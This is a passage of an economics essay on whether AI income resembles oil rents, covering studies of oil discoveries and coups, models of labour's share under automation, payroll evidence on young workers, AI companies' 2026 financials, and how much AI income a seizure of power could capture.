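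Brausmann and Grieg have to assume that the ruler shares enough of the income, because otherwise the opposition attacks immediately. The model also fits AI income poorly, because that income need not run out. If the opposition's share kept growing for decades, it might never have a reason to attack. If the ruler no longer had to share the income at all, the opposition would have no reason to wait.

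To test the model, Brausmann and Grieg used data on 527 autocratic leaders in 121 countries, some of whom ruled in the nineteenth century. Of them, 79 were in office when at least one giant field was found. A leader counts as overthrown if he lost power through a coup, an assassination or a domestic revolution, and 207 did. Leaders who resigned, died naturally or lost power to a foreign invasion do not count.

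An oil discovery reduced a leader's risk of being overthrown by roughly 40 to 50% in most of the comparisons. By one estimate, it more than doubled the time a leader had left before being overthrown, for example from five years to about eleven and a half, but this estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Discoveries in a leader's first three years reduced the risk by about two thirds, while later ones had a smaller effect that could have been chance.

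For coup attempts, they used Powell and Thyne's list, which starts in 1950.

| | Leader had no giant discovery | Leader had a giant discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Years in office | 3,301 | 858 |
| Coup attempts | 163 | 23 |
| Attempts per 100 years | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Successful coups | 63 | 5 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 39% | 22% |
| Successful coups per 100 years | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Leaders with an oil discovery faced about half as many coup attempts per year as leaders without one, and those attempts succeeded about half as often. These raw numbers exaggerate the effect, because leaders who have lasted longer have had more time to find oil and are also safer for other reasons. When Brausmann and Grieg compare leaders at the same point in their rule, they find that a discovery makes the wait for the first coup attempt about three to four times as long. They conclude that this delay matters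 more than the lower success rate, which was not statistically significant. But only five coups succeeded after a discovery, which is too few to rule out an equally important effect on success.

Two checks support the claim that oil discoveries make leaders safer. The effect became stronger when Brausmann and Grieg accounted for the number of exploratory wells, so it probably doesn't arise because stable countries attract more drilling and therefore find more oil. They also found no effect when they dated each discovery five years too early, so leaders were probably not already becoming safer before they found oil.

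Other checks give this finding less support. If the amount of money protects dictators, bigger fields should protect them more, but Brausmann and Grieg found no consistent sign of this. They note that early estimates of a field's size are unreliable, which may hide a real pattern. When they looked only at the first discovery in each country, which is the hardest to foresee, the risk was still lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. A discovery also had no visible effect on a leader's chance of leaving office by *any* route, including elections, resignation and natural death. So oil may affect how dictators leave power more than how long they keep it.

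The reduction in risk seems to come mainly from military coups. When Brausmann and Grieg excluded them, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that leaders who find oil become better at keeping their soldiers loyal or under control, which is the opposite of what Nordvik found for onshore oil. The results may differ because Nordvik studied changes in the price of oil a country already produces, while Brausmann and Grieg studied discoveries and combined those on land and at sea. A discovery that leads to a loan now and years of income later may also give a ruler time to organise his defences before plotters act.

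### Before the money arrives and after

In *Oil discovery, oil production, and coups d'état*, Langø, Bell and Wolford (2022) studied coup attempts around the world between 1980 and 2010. They found that attempts were unusually likely after a country discovered oil but before the income arrived, and that these attempts were likely to fail. Once a country was producing oil, the greater temptation to seize power and the government's greater ability to prevent a coup offset each other.

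This fits the timing condition, under which a plotter may attempt a coup with a poor chance of success if he expects a worse chance once oil money has paid for a better presidential guard. He might not have tried at all without the prize of the oil, but he tries now because he expects his chances to fall.

Langø and colleagues found more coup attempts soon after an oil discovery, while Brausmann and Grieg found a longer wait before the first attempt. The results may differ partly because Brausmann and Grieg put every year from a discovery until the leader leaves office in the same category. This combines a few dangerous years with perhaps twenty safer ones, so the safer years could dominate the result. They also study only autocrats, and most of their evidence is from earlier years. After 1980, their data include only two leaders who made a discovery and were later overthrown, too few to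 estimate the effect in the period Langø and colleagues cover.

If both studies are right, a larger prize produces both more coup attempts and better-defended rulers, but at different times. The evidence for better defences is somewhat stronger and includes Nordvik's results for offshore producers, the military spending that Cotet and Tsui describe, and the longer survival of dictators who found oil. Attempts seem to increase mainly where the defence itself creates a danger, as with onshore oil and large armies, or where plotters expect the defence to improve soon. For many oil producers, therefore, more money does not lead to more coups.

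The years between an oil discovery and the first income from it may be the more relevant comparison for AI. A discovery raises expectations once, whereas expectations about AI could keep rising ahead of what it earns, and each increase would give challengers another reason to act before the incumbent gets stronger. The danger depends partly on who can borrow against the future income. Oil discoveries favour the president, because lenders deal with the government that owns the field. With AI, investors may fund a company instead, which could then grow stronger before the government collects much tax from it.

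## Whether AI income goes to owners or to workers

AI does work that people are paid to do, such as drafting contracts and answering customers' calls, but someone owns it, as they would own an oil well. When a company uses AI instead of a clerk, part of what it used to pay the clerk goes to the owner of the software. AI is not quite like Colombia's coffee, which brought money to farm labourers, or its oil, which brought money to town halls and armed groups.

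Whether AI income goes to owners or workers matters because people have to keep working to receive a labour-like return. A translator who earns more thanks to AI loses that income if she joins a rebellion or goes to prison, whereas a shareholder's dividends don't depend on how he spends his time. Even if every citizen owned an equal part of the AI industry, the dividends would do little to discourage fighting unless the government took away rebels' shares. Equal cash payments do similarly little in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model.

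### Assistance and replacement

Suppose a translator does ten pages a day at $30 a page, and AI lets her do twenty. If the price stays the same, her income doubles to $600 a day. But other translators can use the same software, and if competition halves the price, she is back to $300. The number of translators then depends on how much more translation people buy at the lower price. If they buy three times as many pages, there is work for 50% more translators. If they buy only one and a half times as many, a quarter of the translators have to find other work.

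She also has to pay for the software. If only one company sells it and a page still sells for $30, the company can charge her almost all of the $300 she gains each day. The return is then capital-like, even though the AI only assists her.

Economists usually use *automation* only for replacement. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) define it as technical change that substitutes capital for labour. If a publisher stops hiring the translator and pays $50 a day for software that does her job, she loses $300 a day, the developer receives $50, and the publisher and its readers share the other $250. So replacement certainly hurts the worker, but the AI's owner may receive only a small part of what she loses.

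### How easily machines can stand in for people

Economists often describe the division of income between owners and workers with this production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is the amount of capital (including chips and models), L is the amount of labour, and a is the weight on capital. The important number is σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. The economist Brian Albrecht gives an example in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, substitution is easy and σ is about 2. If firms hardly change the amount of equipment per worker, σ is close to zero.

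In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and the same goes for a machine. The ratio of capital income to wages is then

a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so this ratio rises as capital accumulates. When σ is below 1, it falls. Suppose that a is 0.4, L is 1, and K rises from 1 to 100. At the start, output is 1, the wage is 0.6 and capital income is 0.4, whatever σ is. The results at the end are very different:

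| σ | Output | Wage | Capital income | Capital's share | Capital income ÷ wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 40% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 2.8 | 18.4 | 87% | 6.7 |
| Infinite | 40.6 | 0.6 | 40 | 98.5% | 67 |

With σ = 0.5, the owners have a hundred times as many machines but earn much less from them in total. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe a similar case in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If a few people own all the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so far that the owners' total income falls too, and the people who use the water benefit.

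With σ = 2, the wage rises 4.6-fold even though capital's share of income rises from 40% to 87%. Capital income rises 46-fold, ten times as much as the wage. The colonel with one chance in ten of succeeding needed a prize above $550 million, so $100 million would have been too little. If the value of his career and his possible losses grows as fast as wages, he will now need more than $2.53 billion. But if the $100 million prize grows as fast as capital income, it will be worth $4.6 billion, and he will make the attempt. With σ = 0.5, the same prize would shrink to less than $3 million.

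The prize and the cost of fighting for it can therefore rise together, and the incentive to fight depends on which rises faster. A forecast that AI will make workers several times richer is not enough to tell whether that incentive will grow. The colonel's example assumes that the ruler can take capital income and leaves wages alone, so it overstates the change if owners can protect their income or if the ruler already taxes wages heavily.

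The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, seems to have been below 1 for past machines. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the United States. They also note that capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. This stability is easy to explain if owners and workers need each other.

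Workers' share of income can fall even when σ is low, because new machines may take over tasks that only people could do before. Moll and colleagues report that labour's share of income in the United States fell over the forty years to 2019, and they study automation as a possible cause. The production function above treats all work as the same, so it can't represent machines taking over work task by task.

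### What happens as machines learn more tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks, some of which take a machine much more computation than others. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that limit rises over time. Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all the tasks. In their model, σ measures how easily one *task* can be substituted for another. They assume it is below 1, since a hospital can't make up for missing surgeons by doing more paperwork. But within a task that machines can do, capital and labour are perfect substitutes.

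Suppose an economy has enough machines to do the work of nine times its workforce, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If machines can do none of the tasks, the wage is 1. If they can do half, it is 3.2, because output has risen and people are still needed for the other half. The wage peaks at about 4.3, when machines can do roughly 70% of the tasks. Displaced workers then crowd into the few tasks that remain, and by the time machines can do 90%, the wage is back to 1 and labour's share of income has fallen to 10%. From then on, a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same amount of work.

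Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising. In this example, wages more than quadruple and then collapse while the number of machines stays fixed. In practice, people would also build more machines, which would make labour scarce again and push wages back up. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

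| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They rise forever, along with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse sooner |
| An early burst | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of harder ones remains | They collapse, then recover and rise with output |

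According to a summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output grows by about 2% a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18% a year under baseline AGI. The simulations show what follows from each assumption and are not predictions. Korinek and Suh took the five- and 20-year periods from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

The early burst would temporarily make seizing power more attractive, as a drought does, because wages would be low but anyone who took control could expect a much richer economy later.

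### Higher wages and a vanishing share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about labour's share of income. He has been on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work if it has enough computing capacity, or *compute*, and that compute will grow without limit. He separates *bottleneck* work, which the economy needs more of as it grows, from *supplementary* work, which it could grow without. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

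Machines end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. People can still do this work alongside machines, but each worker then earns only what it would cost to run enough computers to replace her. Pay for supplementary work can't exceed the cost of replacement compute either. If a hotel receptionist earned more than it would cost to run the compute needed for her job, the hotel would switch to AI.

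Wages therefore stop rising while output keeps growing with the amount of compute. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, labour's share is

human compute / (human compute + machine compute)

where human compute is what it would take to reproduce everyone's work. As machine compute grows, this share goes to zero.

Restrepo's figures suggest that the world's computing capacity would have to grow about 800,000-fold before labour's share of income fell to a half. A human brain performs an estimated 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. If replacing one person takes 10^17, replacing eight billion people takes 8 × 10^26, while all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Computing capacity has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2007, and at that rate the necessary growth would take another thirty years or so. It would come sooner if investment in chips sped up, and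 less growth would be needed if software could do a job with far fewer operations than a brain uses, as a calculator already does with arithmetic.

Restrepo also proves that total wages will not be lower than they were before AGI. If they were, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as they did before and earn their old wages. This argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. However, he expects AI to help expand the supply of those too.

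Restrepo's proof and Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages can both be true, because Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing. In the example with nine machines per worker, the wage starts and ends at 1 and never falls below that, yet workers lose more than three quarters of what they earned at the peak. People deciding whether to support a coup are more likely to compare their income with last year's than with what people earned before computers.

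How smoothly wages change depends on whether chips or software limit automation. If the software exists but chips are scarce, firms automate a job only when that becomes worthwhile, and wages adjust gradually. If chips are plentiful and software is the limit, a new program can take over a job at once. A specialist's pay then drops suddenly if her last remaining task is automated, and total wages can also fall for a time.

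### Can capital's share reach 100%?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their essay on his argument, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past, when more capital made workers more valuable. But they argue that once robots can operate without workers, extra robots will stay useful however many there are, and owners' share of income will rise to 100%.

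Those owners are a much smaller group than today's earners. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), Trammell and Patel put US income at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and public company shares at over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Many people's main asset is a house, which isn't used to build or run AI. Private companies are harder to invest in than public ones, and they have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Under current ownership, AI income that goes to owners would therefore reach few people unless the government taxed and redistributed it.

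Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share but doubts that it will reach 100%. For that to happen while labour still has some value, σ must be above 1 and people must keep adding capital forever. They will do so only if the return always covers both the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for waiting and the value that machines lose as they wear out or become obsolete.

In the production function, much depends on the second of these. With σ = 2 and a = 0.4, the yearly return on a unit of capital falls from 40% towards 16% as capital accumulates, but never below it. Suppose savers want 5%. If machines lose 10% of their value each year, investors need a return of 15%. The return is always higher than that, so they keep building and capital's share of income approaches 100%. If machines lose 20% a year, investors need 25% and stop when there is about seven times as much capital as at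 the start. Capital's share then settles at 64%, and the wage is about two thirds higher than it was.

This is a good objection, because the rapid progress that makes AI a substitute for workers also makes last year's chips obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves expect capital to lose value faster in the future. But robots that build robots would make machines cheaper to replace, which would lower the return investors need, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

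The objection matters less for the incentive to seize power than for Piketty's argument about inequality. If capital's share of income rises from 40% to 64%, the ratio of capital income to wages rises from 0.67 to 1.8. The ratio rises whether the share stops there or goes on to 100%, though where it stops affects how much someone could eventually gain by seizing power.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi objects to a different assumption, that people will go on owning the capital and that governments will respect their claims to it. He asks why AI systems would not end up with the wealth themselves. Most forecasts of labour's share assume that property rights are secure, since they describe who receives the income under today's ownership rules, which someone who seizes a state can change.

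### Work that people want people to do

Some economists expect human work to remain valuable however good AI becomes. Albrecht stresses that labour becomes negligible only in an extreme case, and that people's work keeps some value as long as there is anything they do relatively well. Customers may also prefer to be served by a person. A café that replaced its staff with machines could lose the customers who come to chat.

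Such preferences protect labour's *share* only if people spend more on human work as they get richer. If everyone always spends 30% of their income on live music, teaching and other work they want people to do, labour's share can't fall below 30%. If they go to one concert a week however rich they are, human musicians will still have jobs, but their share of the economy will shrink to almost nothing. Patel similarly doubts that sports and restaurants would hold back an economy that was building machines around the sun.

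Restrepo doubts that customers would keep preferring human workers. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Most people would probably choose the AI if it were that much better. Laws that reserve jobs for humans may protect workers more reliably than customers' preferences. Korinek and Suh consider a society that keeps jobs such as judge and priest for humans even when machines could do them, and find that enough of these jobs can keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation can also help workers, but it sacrifices a growing share of output.

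Whoever controls the state would decide whether to keep laws that reserve jobs for people. A ruler who lives on AI profits might want to abolish them, because they reduce the income he can collect. A democratic government whose voters hold those jobs could still keep the laws, but they are a weak safeguard against someone who no longer needs votes.

### What has happened to jobs and pay

The most detailed evidence so far comes from US payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect.

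The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in its sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

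Firms hired fewer young workers, but those who already had jobs mostly kept them. This would fit Restrepo's gradual transition, in which people move away from a kind of work as machines take it over.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also compared AI that replaces workers with AI that helps them, using Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about ten percentage points lower. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. For workers in their forties, a one-standard-deviation increase in this use was associated with growth about two points higher.

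Replacement also seems to be common where AI use is heaviest. Occupations with the highest share of automation each accounted for 0.73% of conversations with Claude on average, compared with 0.05% for those with the lowest. However, these records cover only one company's customers, and Claude itself classifies which conversations are automation.

Pay has barely responded to AI so far. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI. Among new hires in those jobs, it grew slightly faster for older workers and showed no clear pattern for young ones. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs that use a lot of AI, so these figures may miss some gains. Employers are also slow to cut or raise wages, so the effect on pay could come later.

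### How much of this is due to AI?

Several researchers doubt that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise sharply in 2022. This explanation looks weak because Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate hardly changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the employment gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

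Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and employment. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement seems to come from the difference in data.

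Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree weakens the result most. In the main comparison, between the most and least exposed occupations, it shrinks the gap for young workers from 18 percentage points to nine. Differences in education might reflect some other cause of the gap, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so removing the effect of education may also remove part of the effect of AI.

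The payroll sample has too many large firms to represent the whole country. In 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only about two in a national census survey, and the survey gap could have been chance. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT appeared. That explains some of the decline, but they had returned to roughly their earlier position by late 2022 and kept falling for three more years.

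SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs, in both the United States and Britain. But the payroll study, like much of the research Brookings describes, compares occupations by their exposure to AI, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from anything else that affects the same occupations. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in jobs it can automate, but the size of the reduction is uncertain and could be well below 19%.

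For workers as a whole, the current evidence looks most like Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. Most people have kept their jobs and pay, so their outside options have not fallen. This alone doesn't show a labour-like return, and the payroll data show little sign of one beyond slightly better employment for experienced workers whom AI assists. The clearest sign of a capital-like return is in entry-level jobs, where firms seem to be buying AI services instead of hiring. The payroll data don't include profits, so they can't show how much of the money saved reaches AI's owners, though AI companies' revenue has been growing fast.

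Armed groups recruit mostly young people, whose prospects have suffered most, though few unemployed American graduates are likely to join a militia. The officers and officials who could stage a coup are usually older, and there is no sign in the payroll data that people their age have less to lose than before. If AI has affected their decision whether to attempt one, it has probably done so by changing how valuable they expect control to be in the future.

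## How much AI income a seizure of power could capture

How much a group could gain by seizing power depends on how much AI income it could capture. Much of that income cannot be captured, even when it resembles a return on capital.

### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

Anthropic published its full accounts in October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. So about 55 cents of each dollar customers spent on Claude went to companies that supply computing power. Everything else, including staff, cost another 49 cents, which left Anthropic with an operating loss of four cents on the dollar.

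Anthropic's net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), but most of this was an accounting charge that involved no cash payment. Investors had lent Anthropic money that would later convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose with the company's value.

Much of the 55 cents goes to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which spend part of it on chips and electricity. Suppose, as a guess, that 30 cents pay for Nvidia's chips and five for electricity. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of sales. At that margin it would keep about 20 of the 30 cents, and most of the rest would go to its suppliers. The 20 cents is what remains after Nvidia pays for its research, so a large part of it is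 probably rent. The power company keeps a much smaller share of its five cents, because it has to buy fuel or build wind farms.

If a dollar of AI saves the law firm $5 of a clerk's time, the firm gains $4 that isn't part of anyone's AI revenue. Many users also pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, so more than a billion people use it free. Someone who took over OpenAI could start charging them, but many would switch to a rival.

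### How large the prize is now

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to June | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Anthropic | July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | July to September | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Nvidia | Quarter to October 25 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion |

These are all interim figures, which auditors do not normally check as they check annual accounts. OpenAI's are the least certain because it has published no accounts, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* takes the revenue figure from one unnamed person. Differences in accounting also make Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's. The Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in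 its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

Adding up the revenue column would count some money twice, because part of what the developers earn pays for Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter, four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those sales understate data-centre investment because they leave out buildings, power and other makers' chips. Anthropic alone has signed contracts for computing power and other infrastructure that could total $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch).

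Nvidia's profit therefore depends heavily on money that companies are investing in the hope of future AI income. If that income is lower than they hoped, they will buy fewer chips and Nvidia's profit will shrink. An oil exporter's rent also shrinks when prices fall, but it comes from people who are already using the oil.

The US economy produces about $31 trillion a year, and the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Anthropic's annualized sales were $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's were about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two companies' combined sales equal 0.4% of US GDP. Both made operating losses in their latest quarter.

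Nvidia's operating profit is running at $310 billion a year, or 1% of US GDP. Someone who seized the US government and took all of that profit would add 6% to the federal revenue they already controlled. Oil rents are a much larger share of GDP in some oil states, at about a quarter in Saudi Arabia and about 40% in Iraq, according to World Bank estimates for 2019. A quarter of US GDP would be nearly $8 trillion, 25 times Nvidia's current operating profit. Nvidia's profit would reach that level in a little under five years if it doubled every year, or in about twelve years if it grew 30% a year. It more than doubled in the past year, but few companies sustain that growth for long.

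The income that a seizure of power could capture could grow noticeably long before then. If the government took half of all AI profits, about $1 trillion of profit would raise its revenue by 10%, provided that AI did not reduce tax revenue from workers. Profits of that size are conceivable within a few years, but they would still be far below the $50 trillion a year that 80,000 Hours suggests could eventually go to AI labour. That is nearly 400 times what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in.

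Share prices are a rough guide to what investors expect. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* puts Anthropic's market value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. At a 5% return, that is the value of receiving $88 billion a year forever, or 0.3% of today's US GDP. But this income is an average over possible outcomes. The shares would be worth the same if investors saw a nine-in-ten chance that Anthropic would earn nothing and a one-in-ten chance that it would earn $880 billion a year. Only the second possibility matters for the prize claim.

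### Taking a data centre and taking an oilfield

*A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) argues that rulers who want revenue have to bargain with people who can move their wealth out of reach. If a ruler taxes an income stream at rate t, and (1 − t)^e of the original income stays within his reach, where e measures how easily it can leave, he collects the most by setting t = 1/(1 + e). For an oilfield with e = 0.1, he takes 91% of the income that stays and collects 72% of the original. For a business with e = 4, he takes 20% of what stays and collects 8% of the original, because higher rates would drive too much of the income away.

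In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), Boix applies a similar idea to democracy. Voters can't tax mobile capital heavily without driving it abroad, so its owners have less reason to resist democracy than owners of fixed assets such as oil wells. AI income comes from both fixed and mobile assets.

Data centres are the AI assets most like oilfields, because they can't be moved abroad overnight and soldiers can surround them. Unlike oil left in the ground, though, their chips are nearly worthless for advanced AI after ten years. Seizing an AI developer also might not bring any data centres with it. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes one such arrangement, with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion. A usurper who took only Anthropic would owe the rent on that computing power, but a government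 could seize the data centres too.

Staff could leave a seized AI company, just as surgeons can leave a seized practice. Mint cites one estimate that about 2,800 Anthropic employees hold vested shares worth at least $1 million. People with that much money can afford to resign, though a usurper could freeze their shares or close the border. They would also be harder to replace than a drilling crew, because few people know how to build the best AI models, while an oil company can usually hire contractors. If AI systems could do the research, a new controller would need fewer of these people, and their threat to leave would matter less.

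Customers and investors can leave as well. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could cancel at any time. A bank may not want to send its private documents to a company that a junta has just seized, whereas a junta could sell crude oil to almost anyone who needs it. OpenAI would run short of money even sooner without new investment, since it spends more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

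Most of the chips come from abroad. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists dependence on TSMC's factories in Taiwan among the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors. If foreign suppliers cut off a new regime, its existing data centres would keep running, but a fifth of their remaining capacity would become obsolete each year, leaving about a third after five years. Oil states also import drilling equipment, but a producing well can usually operate for years without upgrades.

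An AI model is easy to copy, so a thief could take one without seizing the company that developed it, but the copy would be hard to turn into a large income. Unlike the owner of seized oil, the developer would still have the original and would compete with the thief for customers. The copy would also fall behind as the developer released better versions.

The seizure itself may also destroy income. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson assume that everyone loses part of their income in a coup. Their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, argues that such disruption hurts industrialists more than landowners, because industry depends on more complicated relationships. AI depends on even more of these relationships, among cloud companies, chip makers, researchers and customers in many countries.

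These losses multiply. Suppose $100 of oil sales contains $70 of rent, a coup interrupts a tenth of that rent, and the new ruler can take 90% of what remains. He gets about $57. Suppose instead that $100 of AI spending contains $30 of profit, half of which goes to foreign companies. If departing staff and customers reduce the rest by a third, and the ruler can take half of what is left, he gets $5.

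These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI spending could match oil sales and still offer a ruler much less to capture. That could change quickly. If AI did the research, the chips came from domestic factories and rivals dropped out, profit might rise to $60, all of it at home. If a tenth were lost in the crisis and the ruler took 80% of the rest, he would get $43, more than eight times as much as before, without any increase in AI spending.

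### Will the gains spread or concentrate?

Strong competition between AI developers currently passes much of the gain on to customers. OpenAI cut its prices in 2026, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two of its other models. The Straits Times credits lower prices and better models for OpenAI's recovery after it slipped behind Anthropic by some measures. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth meanwhile slowed from more than 140% to 47%.

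Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured competition at each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies consider a market that scores above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |
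| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

The stages of the AI supply chain closest to the customer are the most competitive. Weak competition at a stage doesn't guarantee high profits, however. One country produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium makes up only a small part of the cost of the finished products, so controlling it is more useful for threatening to stop production than for collecting money.

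Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also push prices down, because a developer can't charge much more than the cost of running a free alternative that is nearly as good. But people still need chips to run these models. If free models made AI cheaper and more popular, they could shift income from model developers to chip makers without reducing the total. Seizing an AI company would then capture less income, while seizing the place where the chips are made might capture more.

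The main force against price competition is AI that speeds up AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as making this Anthropic's central business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer whose AI improves its successor faster than other companies can improve theirs might pull so far ahead that it no longer needs to cut prices. But if several developers reach this point at about the same time, they may still compete with each other, only with better products. Large developers also have an advantage because few companies can sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though these contracts can ruin a company whose sales grow too slowly.

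*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by RAND researcher Sytsma (2026), models when a lead in AI would last. It compares a leading economy with a follower and tracks the gaps in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The gaps can shrink, for example when the follower copies the leader's technology. They can also widen, because using AI generates data and experience that improve it, and the profits pay for more data centres. The leader has a *decisive economic advantage* once these feedbacks keep widening the gap and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

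More surprisingly, Sytsma finds that this can happen even if AI doesn't improve itself. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the technology gap and the usage gap would each shrink by 20% a year if left alone, but each also grows every year by 30% of the other's size. If both gaps start at 10, next year each will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 11. Both keep growing by 10% a year, even though neither would grow without the other. If each added only 10% of the other's size, both would shrink by 10% a year and the follower would catch up.

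When Sytsma ran the model with thousands of assumptions, some leads faded and others grew into extreme dominance. A follower that acted early was much more likely to prevent such dominance. The model assumes that AI can do all human work and that people can deploy it reliably, so it describes what could happen if AI becomes far more capable than it is now. It does not estimate how likely that is.

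Sytsma's model also doesn't show that growing returns to AI would make seizing a government more rewarding. It describes the gap between two economies, and a country could pull far ahead while its companies compete and its citizens receive most of the gains. Control of its government would then be worth more only to the extent that the government could tax those gains. Sytsma himself separates the capacity to dominate from the political intention to use it.

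### What governments have actually tried to take

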